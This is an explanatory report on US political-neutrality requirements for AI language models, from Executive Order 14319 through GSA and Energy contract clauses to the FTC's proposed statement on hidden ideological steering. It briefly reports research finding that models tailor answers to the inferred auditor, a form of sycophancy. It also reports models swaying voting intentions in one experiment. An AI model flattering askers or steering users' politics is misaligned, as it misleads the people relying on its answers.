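# Vague political-neutrality standards for AI models and how developers respond to them

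## What political neutrality can mean for an AI model

A politically neutral AI model is, roughly, one that does not favour one political side over another in what it writes. The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to write answers to prompts and which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the LLMs that federal agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, proposed treating undisclosed ideological steering of AI systems as consumer deception. A developer that wants to comply has to decide what a neutral answer is, but people use the word "neutral" in at least five senses, and an answer can be neutral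 in one sense and not in another.

### Where a developer's choices enter

A developer starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. Somebody has to select and filter that text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three model families whose data are open to inspection, and used other LLMs to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5% of the pre-training documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

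In the next stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, often using human ratings. Without it, a model does not reliably answer questions or take turns in a conversation. Political content is scarcer in this material but more lopsided. In the two post-training sets that Ceron and colleagues examined, both from the OLMo 3 family, the left-to-right ratios were about 6.3 and 4.5 to one. They also put 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires to the models and compared the models' stances on eight policy issues with those in the training documents. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already high before post-training. This suggests that a developer who adjusts only the later stage starts with a model that already leans. The correlation rests on only eight issues, however, and as Ceron and colleagues note, it does not prove that the data caused the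 lean.

Some developers use post-training to encourage balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes rewarding the model for answers that fit chosen character traits, such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also writes even-handedness into Claude's system prompt, the instructions that a developer or customer gives a model before the user types anything, and reports that this can make a substantial difference. The Hoover Institution also found that a simple instruction to be neutral reduced the slant users perceived, apparently because the model used more ambivalent words.

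Last, a developer can add a filter, a separate program that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out that filters built for safety have trouble scoring political bias, and that someone still has to decide how much bias justifies blocking an answer.

The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that there is no "unaltered" model to go back to, since post-training always involves judgements about which answers are better. Even a model with no post-training would carry whatever mix of views was in the data its developer collected.

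### Five meanings, one request

Suppose a user types: "Explain why Congress should raise the minimum wage."

Neutrality can be defined by the developer's intentions, so that a model's answer about wages is neutral if nobody at the company set out to make it favour raising or freezing them. The philosopher John Rawls similarly described a neutral state as one that does nothing *intended* to promote one view of the good life over another. Executive Order 14319 also relies partly on intention, since it forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. But an answer doesn't reliably show what the developer intended. A model that learned better arguments for a raise than against it will write a better essay for the raise, even if no one planned that. And as Fisher and colleagues note, outsiders can never fully establish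 what a decision-maker intended.

Equal treatment of mirrored requests is easier to check. A tester requests an essay, repeats the request with "should not" in place of "should", and compares the two essays. Two requests that are identical except for their political side are called a prompt pair. Anthropic rates the responses to each pair on depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, but it scores well if it writes two equally forceful essays that are each wholly one-sided. Fisher and colleagues express a closely related idea as $M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$, meaning that the model's answer to the same input $x$ should stay about the same when the accompanying metadata change from $K$ to $L$.

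A person who wants equal space for every view within a single answer will object to both essays, because each leaves out the other side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts "asymmetric coverage" as a kind of bias but makes an exception where the user asked for one side, so the minimum-wage essay would pass OpenAI's test but fail one without that exception. Someone also has to decide which views deserve equal space, and giving it can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

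Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes measuring inclusion by surveying each side on whether an answer fairly includes its view, instead of counting words. Stray would then choose the answer with the highest approval rate that all sides share. An answer that 90% of supporters and 20% of opponents found fair would lose to one that half of each group found fair.

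A fourth meaning is agreement with the evidence, whichever side it helps. If the best studies found that a modest increase in the minimum wage eliminated few jobs, a neutral answer in this sense would report that, and it would report the opposite finding just as readily. But Stray observes that a writer can mislead with true statements alone, by choosing which to include. Studies of employment also can't settle how much a low-paid worker's extra income should count against a small employer's extra costs. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) therefore recommends accuracy about facts and neutrality on most lawful questions of value. The minimum-wage request mixes questions of fact and value in one sentence, as political requests usually do.

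Finally, the model can refuse to answer, or hedge by adding so many qualifications that it states no position. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well on safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly on usefulness and on the user's freedom to get the information they want. They also describe a softer form of refusal, avoidance, in which the model offers a related fact, such as the current minimum wage, though even that can sound like an endorsement of the current figure. OpenAI, by contrast, counts refusing a political request without a valid reason as a form of bias.

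The table applies four of these meanings to four ways a model might handle the request and its mirror image, under the same assumption about the job studies. It leaves out intention because a developer could produce any of the four behaviours with or without wanting to favour a side.

| What the model does | Mirrored requests | Equal space | Evidence | Staying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
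| Writes a forceful one-sided essay for whichever side the user names | Passes | Fails | Fails if the essay against the raise hides the studies | Fails |
| Adds a rebuttal of equal length to either essay | Passes | Passes | Fails if the studies come out looking evenly split | Fails |
| Writes either essay but always reports the studies | Fails: only one of the essays undercuts itself | Fails | Passes | Fails |
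| Declines both requests | Passes | Passes, with no space for anyone | Fails: the user learns nothing about the studies | Passes |

Philosophers also discuss neutrality of effect, which requires an answer to leave the balance between the sides unchanged. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts Rawls's view that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once, and that effect is the one to give up. Stray has a more practical reason for dropping it. A developer could train a model so that talking to it changed nobody's vote, but the model would have to hide any good reason a user might have for changing sides, or talk the user out of it.

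### Rules, standards and the chilling effect

A legal requirement can be a precise rule or a broad standard. "Do not drive faster than 65 miles an hour" is a rule, so the driver and the police officer can check the same number. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and someone has to judge afterwards whether the driver met it. Rules are easier to follow but also easier to get around. A standard can cover conduct that its drafters did not foresee, but it leaves some uncertainty beforehand about what it requires. For an AI developer, "publish your system prompt" is close to a rule, while "be neutral" is a standard.

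A standard is vague when its wording leaves a careful reader unsure which conduct breaks it, and no decisions, examples or guidance fill the gap. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is not vague in this sense, because courts have decided so many driving cases that most people know roughly what a reasonable speed is. R Street, a free-market think tank, complained that the administration's 2025 demand for models free from "top-down ideological bias" was vague. Neither "top-down" nor "bias" had a formal definition, so this administration and later ones could read the phrase as they saw fit. A developer with only those words to go on cannot tell whether an official would object to the one-sided minimum-wage essay, to a refusal to write it, or to neither.

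A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or conduct because they fear a penalty. A related response is over-compliance, which means doing more than a rule requires in order to be safe. If a company's lawyers thought an essay was probably lawful, but the company trained its model to refuse to write it anyway, users would lose a lawful answer even though no official had forbidden it. The company might instead add a disclosure, or decide that enforcement is unlikely and change nothing. Knowing that a rule is vague is not enough to predict which of these a developer will choose.

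### The case for requiring neutrality

The argument for neutrality starts with the number of people these models reach. A few companies' models answer political questions for very many people, in private, with nobody there to offer an opposing view. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. Stray reports an experiment from early 2024 in which discussing politics with several different LLMs made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, which is more than the margin in some elections. The experimenters had told the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", so the result is better evidence that such conversations can change voting intentions than that ordinary ones do.

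Researchers also tend to report a lean to the left. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* found left-leaning bias in most of the systems it covered, and the Hoover Institution found that users perceived a slant towards Democrats in the models of every company tested. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, summarises a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments while Gemini gave both kinds. Questionnaire studies need to be read with caution, because Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that standard audits partly pick up models adapting their answers to whoever they infer is asking. This makes any particular score less reliable, but it would not reassure a conservative user who gets a worse essay than a liberal user does.

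Competition may not correct the problem, because people tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, as Fisher and colleagues note. Without a shared standard, technology executives in effect decide which way the models lean, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Those who want public rules can fairly ask why unelected people should make that decision. There is also a moral case for neutrality that does not depend on which way models lean now. Neutrality lets people make up their own minds, and it suits questions on which reasonable people disagree and nobody can be sure who is right.

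Political neutrality requirements are easiest to defend in government purchasing, because a public employee who drafts letters with an LLM is writing on behalf of citizens of every party. In *Evaluating the "Woke AI" Executive Order*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2025) separates "strong" neutrality, a view from nowhere that no model can have, from "weak" neutrality, which requires a model to avoid firm, unsolicited stances on contested issues, or at least to make it plain to the user when it takes one. He thinks it reasonable for a government to want weak neutrality and to prefer a tool that informs over one that preaches.

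### The missing baseline

Calling an answer biased implies a standard that it departs from, but there is no agreement on what that standard is. Fisher and colleagues argue that it can't be the political centre, because moderate views are a political position too. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour the side that is already stronger. Companies that measure bias have the same problem. Anthropic states that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. When OpenAI wrote ideal answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, they did not get a perfect score under its own grading scheme.

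Defenders reasonably reply that neutrality comes in degrees. One model can be more neutral than another even if no model is fully neutral, and Fisher and colleagues, despite their paper's title, recommend trying to get closer. Stray's surveys would provide a rough baseline by letting the parties to a dispute judge the answer, but someone must still decide who the parties are and whether they include, for instance, people who believe the earth is flat. On the most bitterly disputed subjects, the shared approval rate might be very low. Stray suggests perhaps 20% for the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Weak neutrality also has a gap, because it rules out only unsolicited opinions, and the user who requested the minimum-wage essay asked for one.

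The objection is therefore stronger against penalizing a lack of neutrality than against treating neutrality as a goal. A developer can aim at several approximations and accept some failures, but an official who withholds payment or brings a case has to say that a particular answer, or a particular way of building the model, violated the standard. Whoever sets the standard can also change it. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that a later FTC could use the same authority against a model's treatment of climate science or vaccine safety.

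### Main US steps, July 2025 to December 2026

- 23 July 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14319.
- 11 December 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14365, and the White House Office of Management and Budget issues Memorandum M-26-04.
- 6 March 2026: The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, publishes its first draft AI contract clause, according to JD Supra (2026).
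- June 2026: GSA seeks comments on a revised draft by 3 August, as Edwards (2026) reports in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*.
- 7 July 2026: The Federal Register publishes the FTC's proposed policy statement.
- Late September 2026: GSA issues the final clause, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.
- 19 October 2026: The clause takes effect.
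- 6 November 2026: Scheduled date for adding the clause to GSA's standing supplier contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

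## Contract texts: what US agencies require of the models they buy

Executive Order 14319 works through federal contracts. It places no duty on models sold to the public, and in the Federal Register text President Trump accepted that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" those. Agency heads may buy only LLMs developed in line with two requirements, called the Unbiased AI Principles. Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means that it is a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Agencies must include both principles in every new LLM contract.

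Other officials then had to turn the order into contract terms. Vought (2025), the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), instructed agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum usually cited as M-26-04. GSA, which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through, drafted a clause in March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In May the Department of Energy gave its contracting staff their own clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). In June GSA put a heavily revised draft out for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA's final wording, issued at the end of September, differs so much from both drafts that it counts as a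 sixth text.

### What each text forbids

The truth-seeking principle barely changed in most of these steps, while the neutrality principle changed repeatedly. The table's June row follows the wording quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, and the last row follows Will's account of the final clause.

| Text | Names diversity, equity and inclusion? | Test | Exempt judgments | Strength of the supplier's duty |
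| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | Yes | Mainly intention: "intentionally encode" | Those the user prompts or can readily see | Agencies may buy only models that comply |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | No | Same as the order | Same as the order | Agencies must put compliance into contracts |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Mainly intention: "intentionally encode" | None | "Commercial efforts" |
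| Energy clause, May 2026 | No | Mainly effect: "systematically favor or disfavor" | Perspectives the user explicitly requests | Must "ensure" neutral default responses |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | No | Mainly intention: "intentionally introduce or embed" | None in the quoted wording | Must "ensure" compliance |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | No | No express neutrality duty, only accuracy and objectivity | Not needed | "Reasonable efforts" |

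The order gives one example of an ideological dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and its preamble lists what DEI covers, including "unconscious bias", "intersectionality" and "systemic racism". The preamble also describes three incidents that prompted the order. Two involved image generators, although the binding part of the order covers models that write text. Vought repeated the neutrality principle in M-26-04 but left out the DEI example. GSA restored the example in March, writing out DEI in full, and removed it in June, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) points out.

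Without the example, the requirement applies on its face equally to conservative and progressive dogmas. It is also vaguer, because suppliers no longer have any example of what officials mean by a dogma. A careful lawyer would consult the order, which is still in force, and conclude that officials are still most likely to object to DEI.

Under the neutrality principle, models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments". If a model leans left because of the web text it learned from, without the developer intending it, the developer has not broken the rule for developers. Whether the model has broken the rule for models depends on whether software can "manipulate" an answer when no person meant it to. Unintended lean is probably the ordinary case, given the lean that Ceron and colleagues found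 in training data.

GSA's June draft kept the word "intentionally" but listed ways of embedding a judgment, including "training data selection", fine-tuning, system prompts and the reference documents a system looks up while answering. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, observe that this covers not only the model but its whole configuration, which the developer often doesn't control. An integrator, a company that adapts someone else's model for an agency, usually writes the system prompt and picks the documents. Under the draft's list, a developer who knowingly trains on a collection that leans one way has arguably selected the lean, though most people wouldn't describe that as embedding a political judgment on purpose.

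The Energy Department's clause mostly does not depend on the developer's intention. A contractor promises that the system's default behaviour, meaning how it answers when the user has not asked for a particular perspective, will not "systematically favor or disfavor" one party, ideology or point of view. An official can check that against the model's answers without knowing the developer's motives. The word "intentionally" appears only in a ban on partisan framing in answers to general informational questions. Oddly, the definitions in the accompanying letter repeat the order's test of intention and both of its exemptions, but it is the clause that the contractor signs.

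The order lets a developer encode an ideological judgment that is "readily accessible to the end user", and it told OMB to let suppliers show this by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A company could therefore build a political viewpoint into its model and comply by disclosing it. GSA's March draft copied the prohibition but left out this exemption. The Energy Department's clause exempts perspectives that the user explicitly requests, but not those that the developer only discloses.

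### One job advertisement, six texts

Suppose a federal employee asks a model to draft a job advertisement for an engineer, and the model ends it with a paragraph encouraging people from under-represented groups to apply. This could happen in at least three ways. The model may have learned to do this from advertisements in its training data, without anyone planning it. The developer may have included an instruction to add the paragraph in the system prompt, and published the prompt. Or the employee may have asked for the paragraph.

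| Text | Nobody planned it | The developer planned and published it | The employee asked for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14319 | Arguable | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| M-26-04 | Arguable, with less to go on | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| GSA draft, March | Arguable | Breach | Unclear |
| Energy clause | Breach, if the paragraph promotes a "viewpoint" and the model adds it regularly | Breach, on the same conditions | Allowed |
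| GSA draft, June | Arguable | Breach, if the paragraph is "ideological" | Unclear |
| GSA final clause | No clear breach | No clear breach | Allowed |

An official could read any of these texts differently, but some of the conflicts between them are hard to resolve through interpretation. Publishing the instruction probably protects the developer under the order and M-26-04. Under GSA's March draft, it would have come close to admitting a violation, because the published prompt proves that the developer acted intentionally and the draft had no exemption for disclosure. Of the six texts, only Energy's clause makes the unplanned paragraph a fairly clear problem, and even there an official must first decide that encouraging a wide range of applicants is a viewpoint.

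The two GSA drafts leave it unclear whether a model may write the requested paragraph, but only because they omit the order's exemption. A contractor could argue that a model following an employee's instruction encodes no ideology except the employee's. That reading is sensible, but the contractor would depend on an official accepting it, whereas the order made the exemption a right.

A supplier also could not count on avoiding these questions by having its model decline political requests. GSA's March draft barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although it would not have required anyone to retrain a model to comply. Two law firms that advise contractors disagree about whether the June draft kept this ban. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that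 it was dropped, whereas Letson and colleagues list it among the provisions that stayed.

### Who judges a model

M-26-04 leaves each agency to get enough information from the supplier to decide whether a model complies. No central office certifies that a model is neutral. In practice, much of this work falls to a contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, administer and end a contract. The cover page of Energy's letter reserves the "definitive interpretation" of the letter's effect on the department's contracts to Energy's contracting officers. A developer that sells one model to ten agencies may therefore face ten judgments, some under differently worded clauses.

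Before the Department of Energy asks for bids, the office that wants the system must prepare an impact assessment covering issues including civil rights, privacy and the bias testing the system will need. If the system's output will be a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people, such as those about their benefits or safety, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing and lawyers must review the purchase. Neither these officials nor the contracting officers get a definition of "ideology" or "viewpoint".

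M-26-04 gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to set up a process through which staff who use an LLM can report outputs that violate the principles. Suppliers must offer a way to receive this feedback, such as an ordinary inbox. The Department of Energy's contractors must also sort and address the reports, and summarise them for the department on request. The reports will reveal some faults that no test would find, but they will also include complaints from people who just disliked an answer. A contracting officer has to distinguish these complaints from reports of real faults.

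### Documents and tests

M-26-04 sets a low minimum for disclosure. An agency must request an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may do with the model, and a model, system or data card, which summarises details such as training, known risks and test scores. It must also request user guides and a feedback channel. Developers typically write documents like these for all their customers.

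An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model directly, may request a longer list of information:

- what the developer did before and after initial training that affects factual accuracy;
- system prompts, especially on how the model should answer when evidence is incomplete or open to interpretation;
- the kinds of output that filters block;
- results and methods of bias tests, for which Vought gives prompt pairs on political topics as an example;
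- any training done abroad, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules;
- changes that a reseller or integrator made to somebody else's model.

Vought told agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. He also accepted that a reseller may have little to disclose if the developer won't cooperate, and that neutrality will matter less in some products than in others. His example is a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, for which truth-seeking is probably the more relevant principle.

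The Department of Energy's clause requires the contractor to run documented evaluations for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", including prompt pairs where feasible, and to verify every year, or on another schedule the government sets, that the system still complies. The clause doesn't specify a passing score. It is also unclear who writes the questions, since the evaluations use "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor could read that as permission to propose its own test or as an instruction to wait for the department's.

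GSA's March draft reserved the government's right to run automated assessments of models at any time, using its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The government could share the results but did not have to reveal the questions or the method. The draft also classed the benchmarks as government data, which contractors could not use to improve their models, so a contractor apparently would not have been allowed to train on the questions even if it had seen them.

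The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train the model to answer those well and leave everything else as it was. But a secret test also keeps the supplier from learning what the government means by "neutral", which the written standard leaves open. GSA's June draft partly addressed this problem. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA would have had to reveal the benchmarks if it cited bias as the basis for action against a contractor, but not before then.

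The final clause still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In an interview for *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supported evaluating models for bias but said she didn't know what that phrase meant. She worried that an agency could label some kind of content ideological and refuse to work with a company because of it. For example, the unrequested paragraph in the job advertisement breaks no express neutrality duty, since GSA removed the ban on embedding ideological judgments, but a government test could still count it against the model.

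### What a supplier stands to lose

The order requires contracts to charge a supplier for decommissioning, roughly the cost of removing its model from the agency's systems, if the agency ends the contract for noncompliance. The supplier first gets "a reasonable period to cure", or fix, the problem. GSA's March draft included the charge but not the cure period. It also set no limit on the cost and, as Crowell & Moring note, did not require the government to explain its decision.

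GSA's June draft restored these protections. A contractor would have owed decommissioning costs only if it had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem, and the contracting officer would have had to cap those costs in advance at a percentage of the contract's value. But Pullin and colleagues identify the neutrality provisions as the one area where the draft became stricter. It would have required contractors to "ensure" compliance, while the earlier version required only "commercial efforts." No developer can ensure that every answer complies, because the system produces different text each time someone uses it.

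According to Will, the final clause caps the contractor's liability at 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the contractor could owe up to $500,000, on top of the work it lost. But GSA also widened its power to suspend a model. Both drafts allowed suspension until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause allows it "at any time".

Energy relies on ordinary contract remedies. If the department reasonably determines that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it may send written notice, and the contractor must then carry out an acceptable corrective plan within a set period at its own expense. If that fails, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation or end the contract. The evaluation could cost a company that depends on government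 work the most, because other agencies consult such records when choosing suppliers. Energy's clause does not mention decommissioning costs, although the order requires contracts to provide for them.

### A paperwork duty, or a real risk?

Read on its own, M-26-04 looks mild. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) compared it to how the government would treat any high-risk contract, and found the word "woke" only where Vought cited the order's title. Suppliers hand over documents they mostly already have. The memorandum ties termination to a supplier that "refuses to take corrective action", so one bad answer, or even a persistent lean that the supplier is working on, should not lead to termination. Some of this restraint comes from the order itself, which directed OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive and let suppliers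 comply in different ways.

The opposing argument depends on the word "material". A material requirement is important enough that breaking it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract, and Vought told agencies to identify the relevant requirements as material to both eligibility and payment. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material requirement in order to be paid can also owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A supplier that promises neutrality and is later found to have internal tests showing a political lean would have reason to worry. It would also have a defence, since it is hard to prove that a company knowingly broke a promise whose meaning is unsettled.

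It is unclear which requirements must be material. Vought refers to those "identified in (a) and (b)", which most naturally means the minimum and enhanced disclosure lists. On that reading, a supplier risks its payment by withholding a document, but not by selling a politically biased model. The Department of Energy's clause goes further by making both the transparency obligations and "compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles" material requirements and conditions of the government's duty to pay.

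The mild reading fairly describes OMB's memorandum, M-26-04, but is a poor guide to what an agency may do with it. The Department of Energy started from the memorandum and wrote a promise about how the model will behave. GSA's drafts went in a similar direction until August. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with serious objections to the draft that month.

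GSA's final clause requires much less than the drafts did. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to have its LLM prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. The clause no longer lists the Unbiased AI Principles, but GSA may still request documents and testing methods related to them. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Will that the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration with a political agenda could still interpret "objectivity" broadly, though he saw less room for that than in the drafts.

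Because of the retreat, GSA's clause falls short of the order, which still requires agencies to include terms making each LLM they buy comply with both principles. An agency that buys through GSA could decide that the clause is close enough, or it could add its own neutrality wording. If it added wording, the supplier would again face terms similar to Energy's clause, despite GSA's concessions.

### Exemptions and expiry

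M-26-04 does not bind national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also does not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work. An agency that gets a model under a free, open-source licence should check the model against the principles but need not impose the contract terms. Agencies should apply the guidance to image and voice generators where practicable. They should add the new terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

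Energy's letter leaves out the department's management and operating contracts for now because the policy is difficult to apply to research. Companies and universities run most of the national laboratories under such contracts, so a large part of the department's scientific work falls outside the clause. The letter also gives Microsoft's Office programs as an example of common commercial products that may be exempt. By contrast, GSA's final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that contain an LLM if the LLM is a material feature and government data passes through it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The same writing assistant could therefore be exempt under Energy's letter but covered by GSA's clause.

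The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its issue, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date. The Energy Department's letter stays in effect until the department replaces or cancels it. A supplier that has signed a clause remains bound by its contract.

### The position in December 2026

GSA's clause has final wording and is in force, but it isn't yet a codified regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its purchasing rules that it can adopt before completing a formal rulemaking. Will reports that contracting officers could use the clause before its October effective date and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through a rulemaking with another round of public comment. By October, GSA had announced no dates for that process.

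It is unclear whether any agency has refused or ended a contract because a model broke the Unbiased AI Principles. Advocacy groups asked OMB to bar Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from federal use under the principles, but it is also unclear what OMB did with the request. Outside groups cannot compel an answer to such requests, because the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, and the reporting process in M-26-04 is for agency users.

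The government fell out with one large AI supplier in this period, but for a different reason. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* places the March draft just after a "very public breakup with Anthropic", reportedly over whether the government could use the company's models for all lawful purposes. GSA's March draft claimed a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", but GSA dropped that claim in June. An agency can also pass over a supplier at the bidding stage, or suspend its model under GSA's final clause, without ruling that the model was biased. Suppliers may take the risk of losing business this way seriously even if no agency ever publishes a finding against a model under the neutrality principle.

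## Consumer-protection and state texts: neutrality outside government purchasing

The purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but consumer-protection law covers nearly every company that sells to the American public. In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying this law to hidden political objectives in AI models. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, and Missouri's attorney general had invoked one against four chatbot makers a year earlier.

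### The order behind the statement

The FTC was acting on Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly directed against state AI laws. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that could force models to produce false results.

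The resulting draft, the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), therefore has two purposes. It warns developers against secretly pursuing political aims, and it gives them and the administration an argument against state laws on discrimination. The FTC voted 2–0 to publish it and took comments until 31 July. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August. It is unclear whether the FTC has since adopted a final version or brought any case that relies on it.

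Even a final version would not bind anyone directly. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To win a case, the FTC would still have to prove deception under the statute, and a court would interpret the statute for itself. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it.

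### The deception test

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot checks every answer against medical journals, but the chatbot checks none of them. A reasonable person would believe the claim, and people would probably choose the product because of it. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was fooled, since the test is whether the claim was likely to mislead.

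The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern claims of this kind. It acted against DoNotPay over a service marketed as a substitute for a lawyer, and against Evolv over a scanner marketed as detecting weapons. Developers seldom promise political neutrality in terms this easy to check. To treat hidden political aims as deceptive, the FTC usually has to show that the company implied a promise of neutrality.

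### From a slogan to a violation

The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers in their marketing, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to produce the best output possible within technical and resource limits. It quotes promotional phrases from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "truth-seeking AI companion". It also cites a figure that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. The FTC concludes that consumers reasonably expect answers not distorted by a hidden ideological objective.

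Sayyed (2026) criticises this step most closely in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and supports several parts of the draft. But he points out that under the 1983 policy, slogans like these are puffery, vague praise that ordinary buyers do not take literally. Where an implied claim is not clear from the advertisement itself, the FTC is supposed to produce evidence, such as a survey, of what consumers took it to mean. The 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how the developer trained the model. They may well expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

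The draft next defines steering as designing a system to serve objectives other than those users request or expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". A similar case would be a model trained to hide studies of job losses from a user who asks how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate.

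Most design choices are harder to classify. The FTC accepts that a system usually pursues several objectives at once, such as clarity, brevity and accuracy, and that users often expect this. It admits in a footnote that the exact line of what counts as bias "may be difficult to draw", and says only that forcing a system to put one ideological objective above everything else crosses it. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) calls this footnote the draft's key assertion. Few developers would recognise their own models in that description, so it gives little guidance to a company that, for example, lists fairness to minority groups among twenty training goals.

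The developer's reasons for steering a model's answers make no difference. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* lists several that the FTC has in mind, including public pressure over politically sensitive answers, the developer's own policy preferences and compliance with state law. But the steering must be deliberate, so the FTC excludes hallucinations (false statements caused by a model's technical limits), although a company could break the law by misstating how often they occur.

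A political lean that a model picked up from its training data, without anyone intending it, would probably be excluded for the same reason. If so, the draft does not cover what is likely the most common source of lean. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a lean that a developer has measured and decided to leave. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia, raises a similar problem about hallucinations. As the technology improves, developers may become able to prevent them, and leaving them in would then be a design choice.

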